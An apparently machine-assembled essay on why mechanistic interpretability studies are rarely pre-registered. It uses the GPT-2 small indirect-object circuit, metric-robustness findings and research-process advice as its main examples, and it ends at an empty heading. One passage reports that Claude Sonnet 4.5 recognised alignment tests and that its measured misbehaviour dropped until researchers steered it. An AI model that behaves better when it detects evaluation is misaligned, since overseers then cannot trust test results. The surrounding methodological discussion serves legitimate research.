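# Why interpretability research is rarely pre-registered

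## What pre-registration is and how rarely interpretability has used it

Pre-registration means recording a study's hypotheses, methods and analysis plan, with a time stamp, before seeing the results. It became standard for clinical trials over the past two decades, and psychologists and other social scientists have increasingly adopted it. Interpretability researchers, who explain a neural network's behaviour by examining its internal workings, have rarely used it.

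A neural network learns its abilities through a training process that developers design, and in most cases the developers do not know how the network produces those abilities. Researchers in the "mechanistic" branch of interpretability look for the components and computations that cause a given behaviour. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) divides this work into three steps: break the network into parts, form hypotheses about what each part does, and test whether the hypotheses are correct, which is the step pre-registration applies to.

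### A claim about 26 attention heads

A well-known example of such a hypothesis comes from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022), which studied GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary", a task the paper calls indirect object identification. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which move information from one word position to another, and Wang and colleagues claim that 26 of them produce most of the model's performance on this task. Some of these heads detect that a name has occurred twice, others steer attention away from the repeated name, and others copy the remaining name to the output. Researchers call such a set of components a circuit.

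To check the claim, Wang and colleagues switched off the attention heads outside the circuit by replacing each head's activity with its average over similar sentences containing three unrelated names (mean ablation). They then measured how strongly the model still preferred "Mary" to "John" using the logit difference, the gap between the two names' raw scores before the model turns them into probabilities. The whole model averaged 3.56, and the circuit alone came within 0.46 of that, so it recovered 87% of the performance.

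The circuit did worse on a test of completeness, meaning whether it contains everything the model uses for the task. Wang and colleagues removed the same heads from the circuit and from the full model and compared what was left. Removing heads at random produced small gaps. When they searched for the worst case, they found sets of heads whose removal produced a gap of 3.09, nearly as large as the model's original preference, and they reported this failure themselves.

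### The vocabulary

Most of that study was exploratory. The team worked backwards from the output and used each result to decide where to look next. *On “Confirmatory” Methodological Research in Statistics and Related Fields* (Lange, Wilcke and colleagues, 2025) defines exploratory research as a search for patterns that generates hypotheses for later studies. Confirmatory research tests a hypothesis fixed in advance, usually on new data. Science needs both, but researchers cannot use the same data for both. *Preregistration of exploratory research* makes this point about biomedical papers that announce a discovery and its confirmation from the same experiment. *The preregistration revolution* (Nosek, Ebersole and colleagues, 2018) describes the distinction as one between prediction and "postdiction", an explanation fitted to existing observations.

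Researcher degrees of freedom are the choices of data, metric, threshold and analysis that remain open while a study is under way. They are useful in exploration but a hazard in a test, because a researcher who can still change the metric after seeing the score can usually find one that gives a pass. HARKing, short for "hypothesizing after the results are known", means presenting a hypothesis as if it had come before the results that suggested it. *A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) distinguishes HARKing, where the researcher keeps the experiment and changes the hypothesis, from fishing, where the researcher keeps the hypothesis and changes the experiment until it works. Neither requires bad faith, and Lange and colleagues note that hindsight alone can produce HARKing.

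Publication bias arises later, when authors and journals favour positive results over negative or inconclusive ones. A time-stamped plan alone does little to prevent this, because no journal has committed to publishing the outcome. In a registered report, as described in *Ten simple rules for writing a Registered Report* (Henderson and Chambers, 2022), authors submit the introduction, methods and analysis plan before doing the research, referees judge the question and the rigour of the design, and the journal commits to publishing whatever the study finds. Researchers use these terms inconsistently. Søgaard and colleagues, for example, use "preregistration" for a plan that referees have reviewed, whereas registries such as the Open Science Framework time-stamp plans without reviewing them. Self-registration is less strict than either, because the researchers freeze the plan themselves, for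 instance in a public code repository, without an independent registry.

### The claim on a registration form

*Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) has the most developed question lists for a field near interpretability, natural language processing (NLP). It starts from the short form on the website AsPredicted, which asks whether any data already exist, what the hypothesis is, how the researchers will measure the key variable, which conditions they will compare, which analyses they will run, what they will exclude and how many observations they will collect. For NLP experiments, the paper adds questions about parameter settings, the data, why the researchers chose those data and how they will split them. A longer version also asks how familiar the researchers are with the data and how much that shaped the hypothesis. For reproduction studies, the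 questions include what would count as success or failure and what the margin of error is.

These lists suit studies in which a researcher scores a system's output. A study of a network's internal parts also needs a line for the intervention. The form below adapts the questions to a new test of the 26-head claim, using numbers invented for illustration.

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| Hypothesis | The 26 heads named by Wang and colleagues, at the word positions they give, are enough for GPT-2 small to prefer the indirect object to the subject. |
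| Model | GPT-2 small with its public weights and no further training. |
| Prompts | 1,000 new sentences from ten new templates. Half name the recipient first and half name the giver first. The script that generates them is attached. |
| Intervention | Mean ablation of every head outside the circuit, using 1,000 three-name sentences built from the same templates. |
| Metric | The circuit's average logit difference divided by the full model's average logit difference. |
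| Threshold | At least 80%, and a higher score than 90% of randomly drawn circuits of the same size. |
| Exclusions | Sentences with a name that the model splits into several tokens, dropped before the first run. No exclusions afterwards. |
| Failure | A score below either bar, whatever other metrics show. |

The hypothesis line names particular heads, which makes a good score stronger evidence than if the heads were chosen afterwards. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026), a study of models that process video and text, named two attention heads before the evaluation, and they ranked first and second of 32. A pair chosen at random would take the top two places once in 496 times. That probability would not apply if the pair had been picked after looking at the ranking.

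Half of the threshold line follows *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024), which proposes formal tests of a circuit against random ones. The other half, the fixed percentage, works together with the failure line. If the hypothesis had been "these are all the heads the model uses for the task", the worst-case search would have refuted it. Without a form, a researcher could then claim only that the heads are sufficient, and the reader would never learn that a stronger claim had failed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) gives this reason for setting numerical bars before the analysis: a claim that misses its bar has failed in a specific way, and nobody can quietly rewrite it.

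Registering a study can be worthwhile even when the model's weights have been public for years. Van Miltenburg and colleagues reach the same conclusion about public datasets, as long as the system's outputs and scores do not yet exist. The form above meets that standard because nobody has run the ablation on the new sentences.

### Three choices that the form closes

Papers ordinarily state their method, as Wang and colleagues did, but readers cannot see whether the researchers chose it before or after seeing the scores it gave. This matters because reasonable methods disagree, as Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024) found in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*. They compared the procedures of seven earlier studies, each of which differed from all the others in at least one respect. Then they re-tested the 26-head circuit while varying the procedure.

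The intervention line specifies what to remove. A researcher can ablate a whole head, which affects everything downstream, or cut single connections between components. Wang and colleagues described their circuit as a set of connections but tested it by removing whole heads. When Miller and colleagues cut connections instead, the score rose substantially. The median was well over 100% at the word positions specified in the original claim, meaning the circuit alone favoured the right name more strongly than the complete model did.

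The same line specifies what replaces the removed activity. Wang and colleagues used an average over many sentences. Resample ablation, an equally respectable method, inserts the activity from one other sentence. It gave systematically lower scores, though the difference was statistically significant only for whole heads. Researchers who use averages still have to choose how many sentences to include, and the score rose with that number.

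The metric line specifies whether to average or divide first. Suppose that on two sentences the full model has logit differences of 4 and 1, and the circuit has 3 and 2. Averaging first gives 2.5/2.5, or 100%. Dividing first gives 75% and 200%, which average 137.5%. Wang and colleagues averaged first. Miller and colleagues got substantially higher percentages by dividing first, and single sentences sometimes reached tens of thousands of per cent, as happens when the full model's difference is close to zero.

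Defensible procedures therefore gave scores from below zero to above 100%, compared with the published 87%. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, extended the exercise on the same model and task. He crossed seven kinds of analytic choice, taking every option from published code, and used each combination to search for a circuit. A fixed rule then turned each circuit into a short statement about where in the network the behaviour sits and how many components it involves. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 yielded a statement, and two drawn at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41.1% of the total) placed the behaviour in the early layers, and the next most common (28.5%) placed it in the late layers. Differences in circuit size explain part of the disagreement, but 27.1% of pairs still conflicted when size was held fixed and left out of the statement. The study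 covers one small model and one task. Pre-registration would have kept a researcher from seeing both answers and publishing the more attractive one, though it could not have shown which layers were right.

### How rare the practice has been

Complaints about untested claims in interpretability predate most of the field's current methods. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) argued that the main obstacle to reliable work was too little emphasis on specific, falsifiable hypotheses. Figures on pre-registration itself are scarce. Van Miltenburg and colleagues searched the ACL Anthology, the main archive of language-processing research, for "preregister" and "preregistration" and found four papers. Two only mentioned the practice. The other two shared their own pre-registrations, one for a collection of Dutch image descriptions with eye-tracking data and one for a study of whether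 neural networks learn human-like preferences about word order.

That count dates from 2021 and covers natural language processing as a whole. No later count of the same archive seems to exist. No one appears to have measured the rate of pre-registration in interpretability, but a few 2026 papers, including Mahale's and *Before the Choice*, set their plans in advance.

Two audits of related questions suggest that the rate of pre-registration in interpretability is low, though neither measured it. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, read ten mechanistic papers, including the one by Wang and colleagues, and looked for a test that could have falsified the causal claim. None had one, though three had a sensitivity analysis, which is a partial substitute. But Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand, say that their figures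 are not estimates of prevalence, and did not record pre-registration. Lange and colleagues surveyed 115 articles from two biostatistics journals that tested statistical methods on simulated or real data, which is similar work. None described any part of its research as exploratory or confirmatory, and only one stated its hypotheses. Many reported that results came out "as expected", so the researchers evidently had expectations that they had not written down for the reader.

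Estimating fairly how often interpretability research is pre-registered would require a list of the papers that count, which is hard to compile. Researchers use the word "mechanistic" inconsistently, as Sharkey and colleagues acknowledge, and influential work appears outside journals and conferences. Lin and Liu's sample, for instance, includes papers that the AI company Anthropic published on its own website. Anyone compiling the list would also have to decide whether to include openly exploratory papers, which have nothing to register. Leaving them out would raise the pre-registration rate, perhaps by a lot.

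The count would also need a search rule. A search for the two words that van Miltenburg and colleagues used would miss a paper that uses only the term "frozen protocol", and it would include papers that merely discuss pre-registration, as half of their own hits did. So someone has to read the hits, preferably two people. When Lin and Liu had two coders judge whether 30 papers disclosed their assumptions, the coders agreed on only 57% of the papers.

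Last, someone must check that the plan came before the data. An independent registry makes this easy. A date in a repository that the researchers control is weaker evidence, and a count that accepts such dates will be higher than one that does not. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI systems, is a usable model for most of this. It registered its protocol and inclusion rules on the Open Science Framework, and human coders checked the classification. But it guarantees only that the registration came before the manuscript was posted, not that it came before the data.

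There are four possible explanations for this rarity. Interpretability may be so exploratory that researchers seldom have a hypothesis definite enough to register before they look inside the model. The field may move so fast that researchers who take time to write a plan risk a competitor publishing first. Researchers may have little to gain, because a striking mechanism brings more recognition than a careful test or a null result. Or they may have nowhere to submit a registered report, since almost no venue for this work accepts them. Søgaard and colleagues cite Gundersen, who complained in 2021 that no AI venue supported pre-registration.

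## The view that interpretability is too exploratory to pre-register

If most interpretability research is exploratory, researchers are right to pre-register little of it. Among advocates of pre-registration, van Miltenburg and colleagues exempt exploratory work, and Bakker, Veldkamp and colleagues (2020), in *Ensuring the quality and specificity of preregistrations*, concede that exploring first can be more efficient when there is no clear theory or the data are complex. Both conditions are common in interpretability.

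### Projects that start without a hypothesis

Neel Nanda, who works on mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind and has supervised more than 20 papers, divides such projects into four stages in *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025). In ideation, researchers choose a problem. In exploration, they run many quick experiments to gain information, often before they know which questions to ask. Understanding begins once they have hypotheses specific enough to write down and some idea of what evidence would show whether they are true. In distillation, they compress the findings into a few claims and build a case that would persuade a sceptic.

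A project might start with the question of what changes inside a language model when its developers fine-tune it for chat. Much later it might produce a testable hypothesis, for example that the model stores a summary of the user's prompt at the marker that closes the user's turn. Nanda says that finding the right question is often most of the work of exploration, and that turning it into a precise hypothesis is often easy after that. He also thinks junior researchers get stuck because they believe they should already have a hypothesis while they are still exploring. A registration form with the hypothesis as its first item could reinforce that mistake.

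In a second post, *My Research Process*, Nanda (2025) warns that the usual framework of hypothesis testing can mislead researchers who are still exploring, because it assumes they can list all the hypotheses. He writes that most of the probability should normally go to "something I haven't thought of yet". As an invented example, suppose a researcher gives 15% to one explanation, 10% to another and 75% to everything nobody has thought of. Even if a pre-registered experiment could distinguish perfectly between the first two, both would probably be wrong.

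Some of the field's successes came from exploratory work. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025) describes how Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic takes an interesting question and tries whatever seems promising until the team understands what is going on. When Anthropic tested its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 for misaligned behaviour, the rate had unexpectedly dropped to 0%, because the model had become better at recognising tests. Lindsey's team tried steering the model, or altering its internal activity in a chosen direction, so that it would act as if it were in real use. The rate rose to roughly 8%. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" before they found a direction in the model's activity that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona. Only then could they propose definite tests, such as whether holding the model to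 that direction made it harder to jailbreak. Nanda thinks the project might have failed if the team had begun by looking for such a test. But he attributes the team's record partly to early access to new models and unusually good judgement, and he does not expect most researchers to have either.

Another, more principled argument for starting without a hypothesis is that earlier researchers often searched networks for concepts they had defined in advance, and some of their findings proved misleading. Vilas, Adolfi and colleagues (2024), in *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from Cognitive Neuroscience*, describe mechanistic interpretability as a reaction to this, an attempt to study models "without a priori theories", but they doubt that it succeeds. Researchers who work upwards from a network's parts still decide which parts to examine, at what level of detail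 and under which conditions, and unexamined assumptions can mislead them too. Researchers could pre-register those decisions even without a hypothesis.

Psychologists have made the most general case for waiting. In *Why Hypothesis Testers Should Spend Less Time Testing Hypotheses*, Scheel, Tiokhin and colleagues (2020) argue that premature tests are counterproductive, and that researchers first need clear concepts, valid measures and some knowledge of where an effect should and should not appear. Interpretability researchers often lack valid measures. Scores for the 26-head circuit varied so widely with the procedure that registering a precise threshold of 80% would have taught researchers little about the model. This is a good reason to work on the measures first, but it does less to justify publishing a percentage from one of them as conclusive.

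### The worry about a bias toward safe questions

Søgaard and colleagues present their arguments as a dialogue between two invented philosophers, Socart, who doubts that pre-registration suits language research, and Zeny, who favours it. Socart says that many projects start from a wish to understand a model's behaviour, or from a gut feeling that something interesting will turn up. His example is Pires and colleagues' 2019 study of multilingual BERT, a language model trained on many languages. They found that the model could apply what it had learned in one language to another, even across scripts, and that this worked best between structurally similar languages. Socart asks how they could have foreseen which dimensions would matter. If shared ancestry had proved more interesting than similar structure, a plan written in advance would have led them to focus on the wrong variable. Zeny replies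 that they could have listed the dimensions they meant to search, or called the work exploratory and registered nothing.

Socart then argues that the exemption would not protect exploratory work for long. If registration brought prestige or helped papers get accepted, supervisors would encourage students to do confirmatory studies. Epidemiologists had the same worry when they debated registration, and two of them, Sørensen and Rothman, feared for the field's "quirky, brilliant work". Critics in other fields object on similar grounds. *Scientist as a Discoverer and Explorer of Unknown Lands* (2026) quotes McDermott, who expects pre-registration to hinder the discovery of the previously unknown.

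Zeny says she would welcome a bias toward confirmatory research. Neither side offers data on how large that bias would be. Hardly anyone in the field registers studies, so registration would have to become much more common before exploration suffered. The worry is therefore a better argument against requiring registration everywhere than against using it more. The refereed plans that Søgaard and colleagues have in mind would carry more prestige than a time-stamped form and take more work to prepare.

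They end by proposing, as a compromise, that reviewers reject a paper for being unregistered only if it is confirmatory and concerns an application where mistakes can do serious harm, such as medical or legal decision support. They argue that in other work a false positive mostly wastes computing and working hours, and that other researchers soon correct it. By that standard, a claim about GPT-2 small could go unregistered, but a claim that some internal signal reliably reveals deception in a widely used model probably could not.

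### No clear moment before the data

In a clinical trial, researchers must register the protocol before they assign the first patient to a treatment. Søgaard and colleagues point out that language research has no equivalent deadline, because the datasets already exist. They imagine Hippocrates studying ten soldiers with brain lesions. He suspects that compassion resides in the heart and reason in the brain. A first look at the soldiers supports only the hypothesis about the brain, so he registers that one and tests it. He presents something he has already seen as a prediction, and readers never learn about the hypothesis that failed. Registering before anyone collects the data would prevent this, but it would also allow only one registered study per dataset, and few papers in the field introduce new datasets. Zeny answers that more new test sets would be good.

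Researchers who analyse existing health and social data have faced the same problem for years. *Preregistration of Analyses of Preexisting Data* notes that the dates on data files cannot show whether the plan came before the analysis, and suggests asking the data's administrators to document when they granted access. But access records cannot rule out all bias, because *Protecting against researcher bias in secondary data analysis* notes that reading earlier studies of a dataset can be enough to bias the next one.

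Interpretability researchers usually have no administrator to ask. Anyone can download GPT-2 small, and an experiment on it can take minutes. Nanda counts these short feedback loops among the field's big advantages over other machine learning. Van Miltenburg and colleagues would accept a registration as long as the system's outputs do not yet exist, but a researcher can quickly produce the outputs and delete them before registering. Someone could run the ablation described in the previous section's form, see that it passes, and then register the form, and no reader could tell. Honest researchers have a milder version of this problem, because they may half remember the result of a similar experiment they ran months ago.

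The same conditions hold for experiments in which language models replace human participants. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) tested models for anchoring, the pull of an initial number on a later estimate, in 2,430 versions of one experiment. The results ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive, so a researcher could have reported a human-like bias, no bias or a reversed one. Horton and colleagues had argued that pre-registration has little point when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds. Vaccaro concludes the opposite, because cheap runs let researchers search for a version that works, and that search is not visible in the published paper.

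Vaccaro is right that experiments that are easy to run increase the need for a record, but they also make the record harder to trust. Her registration template asks researchers to confirm that they have not begun collecting data and to disclose their pilot tests, and she admits that dishonest researchers can lie. A registration in interpretability therefore mainly helps honest researchers hold themselves to a plan and show readers what it was. It gives a suspicious reader much less assurance than a trial registry does. Publishing the code does not solve this problem either, as Vaccaro notes, because other people can rerun only the version that the researcher kept.

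### Exploring first and registering the last test

Nanda's own account of research allows for pre-registration. His third stage exists to test hypotheses, and he asks researchers to be more quantitative there than they were while exploring and to choose any case studies at random. In *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers*, Nanda (2025) also tells researchers to keep track of which results they obtained before formulating a claim and which they obtained afterwards. He considers an interpretation of results already seen "inherently less impressive" than a prediction confirmed by a pre-specified experiment. A private log would satisfy this advice, but readers would have to trust it.

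He adds a warning from his own work. In a study of small networks, he predicted which algorithm a network would use before his team had its key evidence, and he felt very confident. Later researchers found that the network used a different algorithm based on the same branch of mathematics. A prediction can come true for the wrong reason, and registering this one would not have revealed the error.

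The procedure Nanda's team recommends for curiosity-driven projects already comes close to pre-registration. According to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, researchers should explore freely for a period they set in advance (the team aims for two weeks, but says the right length varies) and then look for objective evidence, which can be as simple as a prediction that a given intervention will have a given effect. They can choose this test to fit what they have found and still register it before running it. In one project, researchers studying hallucinations stumbled on internal features that were active when the model recognised the person or thing in the prompt. They then found that steering with these features could make the model invent facts about unknown names or decline easy questions about familiar ones. They could have explored exactly as they did and registered the steering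 test when they thought of it.

*Reducing bias in secondary data analysis* (Thibault, Kovacs and colleagues, 2023) proposes a formal version for existing datasets. The organisation that holds the data first releases a random part, say 1,000 participants out of 10,000. The researchers explore it freely, then write and register an analysis script before they receive the full dataset. In the paper's survey of people who had applied to use a large British health study, 55% agreed that the study should try the idea and 10% disagreed, although 26% said the requirement would make them less willing to use the data. Only 9% of those invited completed the survey, so these figures may not represent the rest.

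No organisation holds back the data in most interpretability research, but researchers can easily make new data. A script can write thousands of new sentences in seconds, which answers much of the complaint about one registered study per dataset. Some recent studies have worked roughly this way. *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), which examines networks trained on fluid flows, explored first and then opened sealed test data once under fixed rules. *A Pre-Specified Construction-Confirmation Test of Operation-Level Causal Transfer* (2026) tried out its tasks on a smaller model before designing the main test.

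Fresh prompts guard against patterns that appeared by chance in the sentences the researcher explored, but not against a method that tends to produce favorable results. Miller and colleagues found that dividing before averaging gave the 26-head circuit higher percentages, and it would probably do so again on a thousand new sentences. A researcher who discovers this while exploring can register the metric that gives higher scores and pass honestly. For this reason, Vaccaro's template has researchers describe their pilot work, including how many versions of the prompts they tried, which models they tested and whether early results shaped the hypothesis. An interpretability form would need a similar line for metrics and interventions.

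Testing on an unseen model is more demanding, and it addresses a different question, whether the mechanism generalizes to other models. The numbers that identify heads in GPT-2 small don't identify corresponding heads in another network, so the researcher has to register a procedure for choosing them instead. For example, the researcher could predict that the heads chosen by a stated rule on 100 sentences will recover at least 80% of the new model's performance on 1,000 others. If that prediction failed, the original claim about GPT-2 small could still be true, but the mechanism would be less general than the researcher had hoped.

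Plans can also include decisions that depend on early results. Vaccaro's template lets researchers register rules such as switching to harder items if pilot accuracy exceeds 90%. Similarly, a circuit study could state which sentence template to use next if the full model fails the task with the first one.

### Which studies registration suits

Visualization researchers have had a similar argument. Besançon, Nosek and colleagues (2024) report on a conference panel about it in *Merits and Limits of Preregistration for Visualization Research*, and sort their field's work by how much registration would help. They think it is likely to be valuable for controlled experiments, evaluations of techniques, performance benchmarks and systematic surveys. They see less value in it for theory papers and for design studies, where researchers revise a design repeatedly as they learn. Papers that present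 a new system would benefit only where they test its performance. The paper does not discuss interpretability, but four common kinds of interpretability study match its categories fairly well.

| Kind of study | Example | Closest visualization work | What to register |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-ended exploration | Asking what the assistant persona is inside a chat model | Design studies | Nothing, though a dated log would help |
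| Test of a mechanism | Checking that 26 named heads are enough for a task | Controlled experiments | Hypothesis, intervention, metric and threshold |
| Comparison of methods | Comparing two ways of detecting a concept inside a model | Technique evaluations and benchmarks | Models, datasets, baselines and the deciding score |
| Tools and theory | Writing a software library, or a mathematical account of how networks store information | System and theory papers | Performance tests only |

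One project can contain several of these, and probing is a typical case. Researchers train a small classifier, the probe, to read some property from a model's internal activity. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 survey of mechanistic interpretability, recommends using probes mainly to generate hypotheses, which researchers should then test by intervening on the model. The probing belongs in the first row of the table and the intervention in the second.

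Comparisons of methods are the easiest studies to pre-register, because researchers usually know what result they expect. Nanda's team, for instance, studied sparse autoencoders, small networks that split a model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. The team predicted that classifiers built from a few of these features would handle unfamiliar data better than ordinary probes. The classifiers mostly did not. The prediction was definite and could clearly fail, so the team could have time-stamped it before the test, however much exploration had come first.

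Besançon and colleagues also respond to the worry that researchers will be unable to change a registered plan. They describe pre-registration as "a plan, not a prison", recommend pilot studies before registering, and say that they have often departed from their own plans and reported the changes. For exploratory work, they suggest keeping a dated record of decisions, like a laboratory notebook that readers can see. One of the panelists, Miriah Meyer, disagreed about design research, where she thought registration could do harm by imposing the standards of hypothesis testing on work with other aims. Her objection applies to the first row of the table and perhaps the fourth. It has little bearing on a paper that reports what percentage of a behaviour a circuit explains, because that paper has already adopted those standards.

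### How much of the low uptake this explains

Because the field is exploratory, it is reasonable not to pre-register open-ended exploration or most work on tools and theory. Nobody has counted what share of interpretability papers fall into these categories, but it may well be more than half. If so, even an ideal field would pre-register only a minority of its papers.

But many papers that begin with exploration end by testing what they found. Wang and colleagues, for instance, found their circuit by exploring and then scored it. The ten papers that Lin and Liu examined all made causal claims, which go beyond proposing ideas for someone else to check. Van Miltenburg and colleagues similarly observe that experimental papers in language research typically have hypotheses, even if the authors do not label them as such. Nanda's own impression is that at least half of papers are basically useless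 because their authors were not sceptical enough. That would be an odd complaint about papers that only offered hypotheses.

Writing down a prediction at that point is also quick. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) describes an automated system that must write a prediction of one to three sentences before it tests what a component does. If the test fails, the system generates a new hypothesis and tries again, so this is still well short of a registration. A researcher at the same stage could complete most of a registration form by adding a metric, a threshold and a set of fresh prompts. The field's exploratory character cannot explain why so few researchers do this.

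## The view that pre-registration is too slow for the field

A researcher who has a testable prediction may still not want to stop and register it. Interpretability experiments are quick, results can become public within days, and someone else may be working on the same question. On this view, registering a plan takes more time than it is worth. The strength of this argument depends mostly on whether anyone has to review the plan before the experiments start.

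### Fast experiments and short projects

Nanda defines a feedback loop as the process of getting from an idea for an experiment to its result. Researchers usually begin a project confused and need many loops to find out what is going on. Each experiment depends on what the last one showed, so they cannot run all the loops in parallel, and the length of a single loop largely sets the pace of the project. Nanda therefore advises researchers to choose experiments by how much they will learn per unit of time, to try code on the smallest model they can, and usually to run a quick, rough test before a slow, conclusive one.

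A plan fixed in advance fits badly with research that relies on many quick experiments. Suppose an ablation takes ten minutes and a registration form takes three hours. In that time the researcher could have run 18 ablations, and the first might have shown that the hypothesis was wrong or the question badly posed, in which case the researcher would need a new form. A clinical trial, by contrast, can last years, so a few hours of paperwork barely delay it.

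Yet Nanda also asks researchers to write a plan and estimate how long each step will take, while expecting to deviate from it a great deal. He thinks plans matter most in the later stages, when researchers are testing hypotheses and writing up. He often works out what a hypothesis confidently predicts, then looks for the quickest experiment that could test it. Researchers who follow this approach have already done much of what registering a test requires.

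Outside deadlines add to the pressure. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes the mentorship programme MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars) as a key point of entry since 2021 for people from outside machine learning. Such programmes last only weeks, so a participant who wants a paper at the end has little time to spare. Conference deadlines have a similar effect, since an author who misses one may wait months for the next.

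AI companies also replace their models within months, and readers can lose interest in a finding about the newest model while the researcher is still preparing the study. This matters to people who test a model around the time of its release, but much less to the many researchers who study old, small models. Wang and colleagues, Miller and colleagues and Mahale all studied the same task in GPT-2 small, in 2022, 2024 and 2026. The model dates from 2019 and was already obsolete, so they didn't have to finish before it was replaced.

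### How one community came to publish on forums

Saphra and Wiegreffe trace the field's publishing habits to two communities with separate origins. The older one grew out of natural language processing and published mostly through academic workshops and conferences. Its members were publishing analyses of how networks represent grammar by 2016. They held the first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018 and gained their own track at the main conference of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) in 2020.

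The mechanistic community started in computer vision. Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in a series of online articles that OpenAI researchers published from March 2020 to April 2021. Researchers from that project then moved to Anthropic and turned to language models. Many people joined the movement from outside language processing, or outside machine learning altogether, because they believed that AI might threaten humanity's survival and that understanding the models could reduce the danger.

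Until mid-2023 this community shared most of its research on blogs and forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, in Discord and Slack groups, or at invitation-only workshops. Its members seldom posted preprints or submitted to academic venues. Saphra and Wiegreffe mention that some members opposed publication because they feared it would help others build dangerous systems, but they do not cite speed as a reason.

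Researchers who post their work on a forum can reach readers the same day, and no editor asks when they formed the hypothesis. But they could also post a dated plan and prediction there in minutes, to an audience likely to comment on it. The date would be weaker evidence than a registry's if they could edit the post afterwards.

Mechanistic researchers, including Wang and colleagues, later began submitting to academic conferences. Members of the older community complained that the newcomers were reinventing existing methods. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one paper had failed to engage with about five years of work on its topic. The newcomers mostly preferred general machine-learning conferences to ACL venues, partly because of ACL's preprint policy, which has since changed.

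The older language-processing community had reviewers and established venues, yet van Miltenburg and colleagues found only two papers in its main archive that shared a pre-registration. This suggests that informal publishing is not the main obstacle to registration, and that moving interpretability research into peer-reviewed venues would not be enough to make registration common. The comparison is rough, because language-processing research also moves quickly and nobody seems to have made a similar count of forum posts.

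### Publishing by AI companies

AI companies have produced some of the best-known mechanistic work, and they can publish it on their own websites without waiting for a journal. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite two such series as blog posts, the OpenAI articles and Anthropic's later reports. One Anthropic report, on sparse autoencoders, appeared in 2023. Saphra and Wiegreffe cite eleven follow-ups from 2024 alone, which suggests how quickly competitors follow up a popular result.

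A company that wants to publish findings alongside a new model has a reason not to wait for reviewers, and a public plan that named an unreleased model would reveal that the model existed. These concerns may well discourage pre-registration, but this is a guess about motives that cannot be confirmed from the publication record.

Some evidence comes from animal research, another field in which companies do confidential work. Priboi, Lalor and colleagues (2026) interviewed 30 animal researchers in Switzerland for *Qualitative study reveals perceived barriers and facilitators of preregistration in animal research*. Interviewees said that scientists in industry either register studies inside their companies or, because of confidentiality agreements, do not register them. Only three of the 30 worked wholly or partly in the private sector, so this is weak evidence even for animal research.

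Internal registration could help an AI company's staff hold themselves to a plan, but outside readers would have to take the company's word for the date. The company could address this by publishing a cryptographic hash of the plan, a short code computed from its text. The code does not reveal the plan, but once the company releases the text, anyone can check that it produces the same code. This would let the company keep a model secret and still prove when it made a prediction.

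### Hours for a plan, weeks for a review

An unreviewed plan delays a study only by the time it takes to write. Nanda would typically spend no more than a few hours on a project plan, and a short registration form should take about as long. Van Miltenburg and colleagues say that in their experience registration adds little work, partly because researchers often have to write a similar description for an ethics board. Most interpretability studies need no ethics approval, so registering them would not save work in this way. Plans can also grow longer, as in economics and political science, where they often run past ten pages and most authors spend a week or more on one.

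A registered report delays the results, because reviewers must approve the plan before the experiments begin. Ordinary conference review also takes months, but authors can post a preprint in the meantime. Review of a plan must also fit around conference calendars that weren't designed for it.

Published figures on the length of this first review are hard to find. Users of the rating site Registered Reports Community Feedback give *PLOS ONE* an average of 3.6 out of 5 for its speed at this stage, and give *Royal Society Open Science* 4.8 for its speed overall. Authors' experiences evidently vary, but the ratings do not show how many weeks the review takes.

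The table below therefore assumes an eight-week review and a 40-hour working week. The first row uses ten weeks to represent a project in a mentorship programme. Nanda measures a project's overall goal in months, so the second row uses six months. The third uses 18 months because the sceptic Socart, in the dialogue by Søgaard and colleagues, says a language-research project lasts one to two years. Each entry shows the added time as a share of the project's original length.

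| Project length | Plan that takes four hours | Plan that takes a week | Review that takes eight weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten weeks | 1% | 10% | 80% |
| Six months | 0.4% | 4% | 31% |
| Eighteen months | 0.1% | 1% | 10% |

The four-hour plan takes up very little of the time in any of these projects. The eight-week review would leave a participant in a ten-week programme only two weeks for experiments, and even a two-week review would take a fifth of the programme. A team with an 18-month project could accommodate the delay more easily, especially if it had other work to do while it waited.

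Neuropsychologists, who study people with brain damage or disease, show a similar split between the two kinds of plan. Binney, Smith and colleagues surveyed 47 of them in the United Kingdom for *Practical Routes to Preregistration*, and more than half had used pre-registration, though the survey was small and probably attracted people who already liked open research. But they also found that only one of the 62 registered reports that the journal *Cortex* accepted from 2018 to 2022 involved such patients, compared with nearly half of the journal's ordinary articles in 2022. Delay is one reason. Another is that reviewers of registered reports often demand large samples, which are hard to find among patients with rare conditions.

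Binney and colleagues describe more flexible registered reports, in which researchers can collect data while reviewers assess the plan, as long as they do not look at the results. This could save months in a study of patients, but would save much less time in a typical interpretability study, where collecting the data may be the quickest part of the work.

The field's pace is therefore a good reason not to attempt a registered report in a short project, but a much weaker reason not to write down a prediction before testing it. Writing one down takes little work, and a team could reduce that work further by recording its usual choices of intervention, metric and exclusions once and referring to them in each new plan. AI agents can also draft plans with little effort from the team.

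### What registration cost researchers in other sciences

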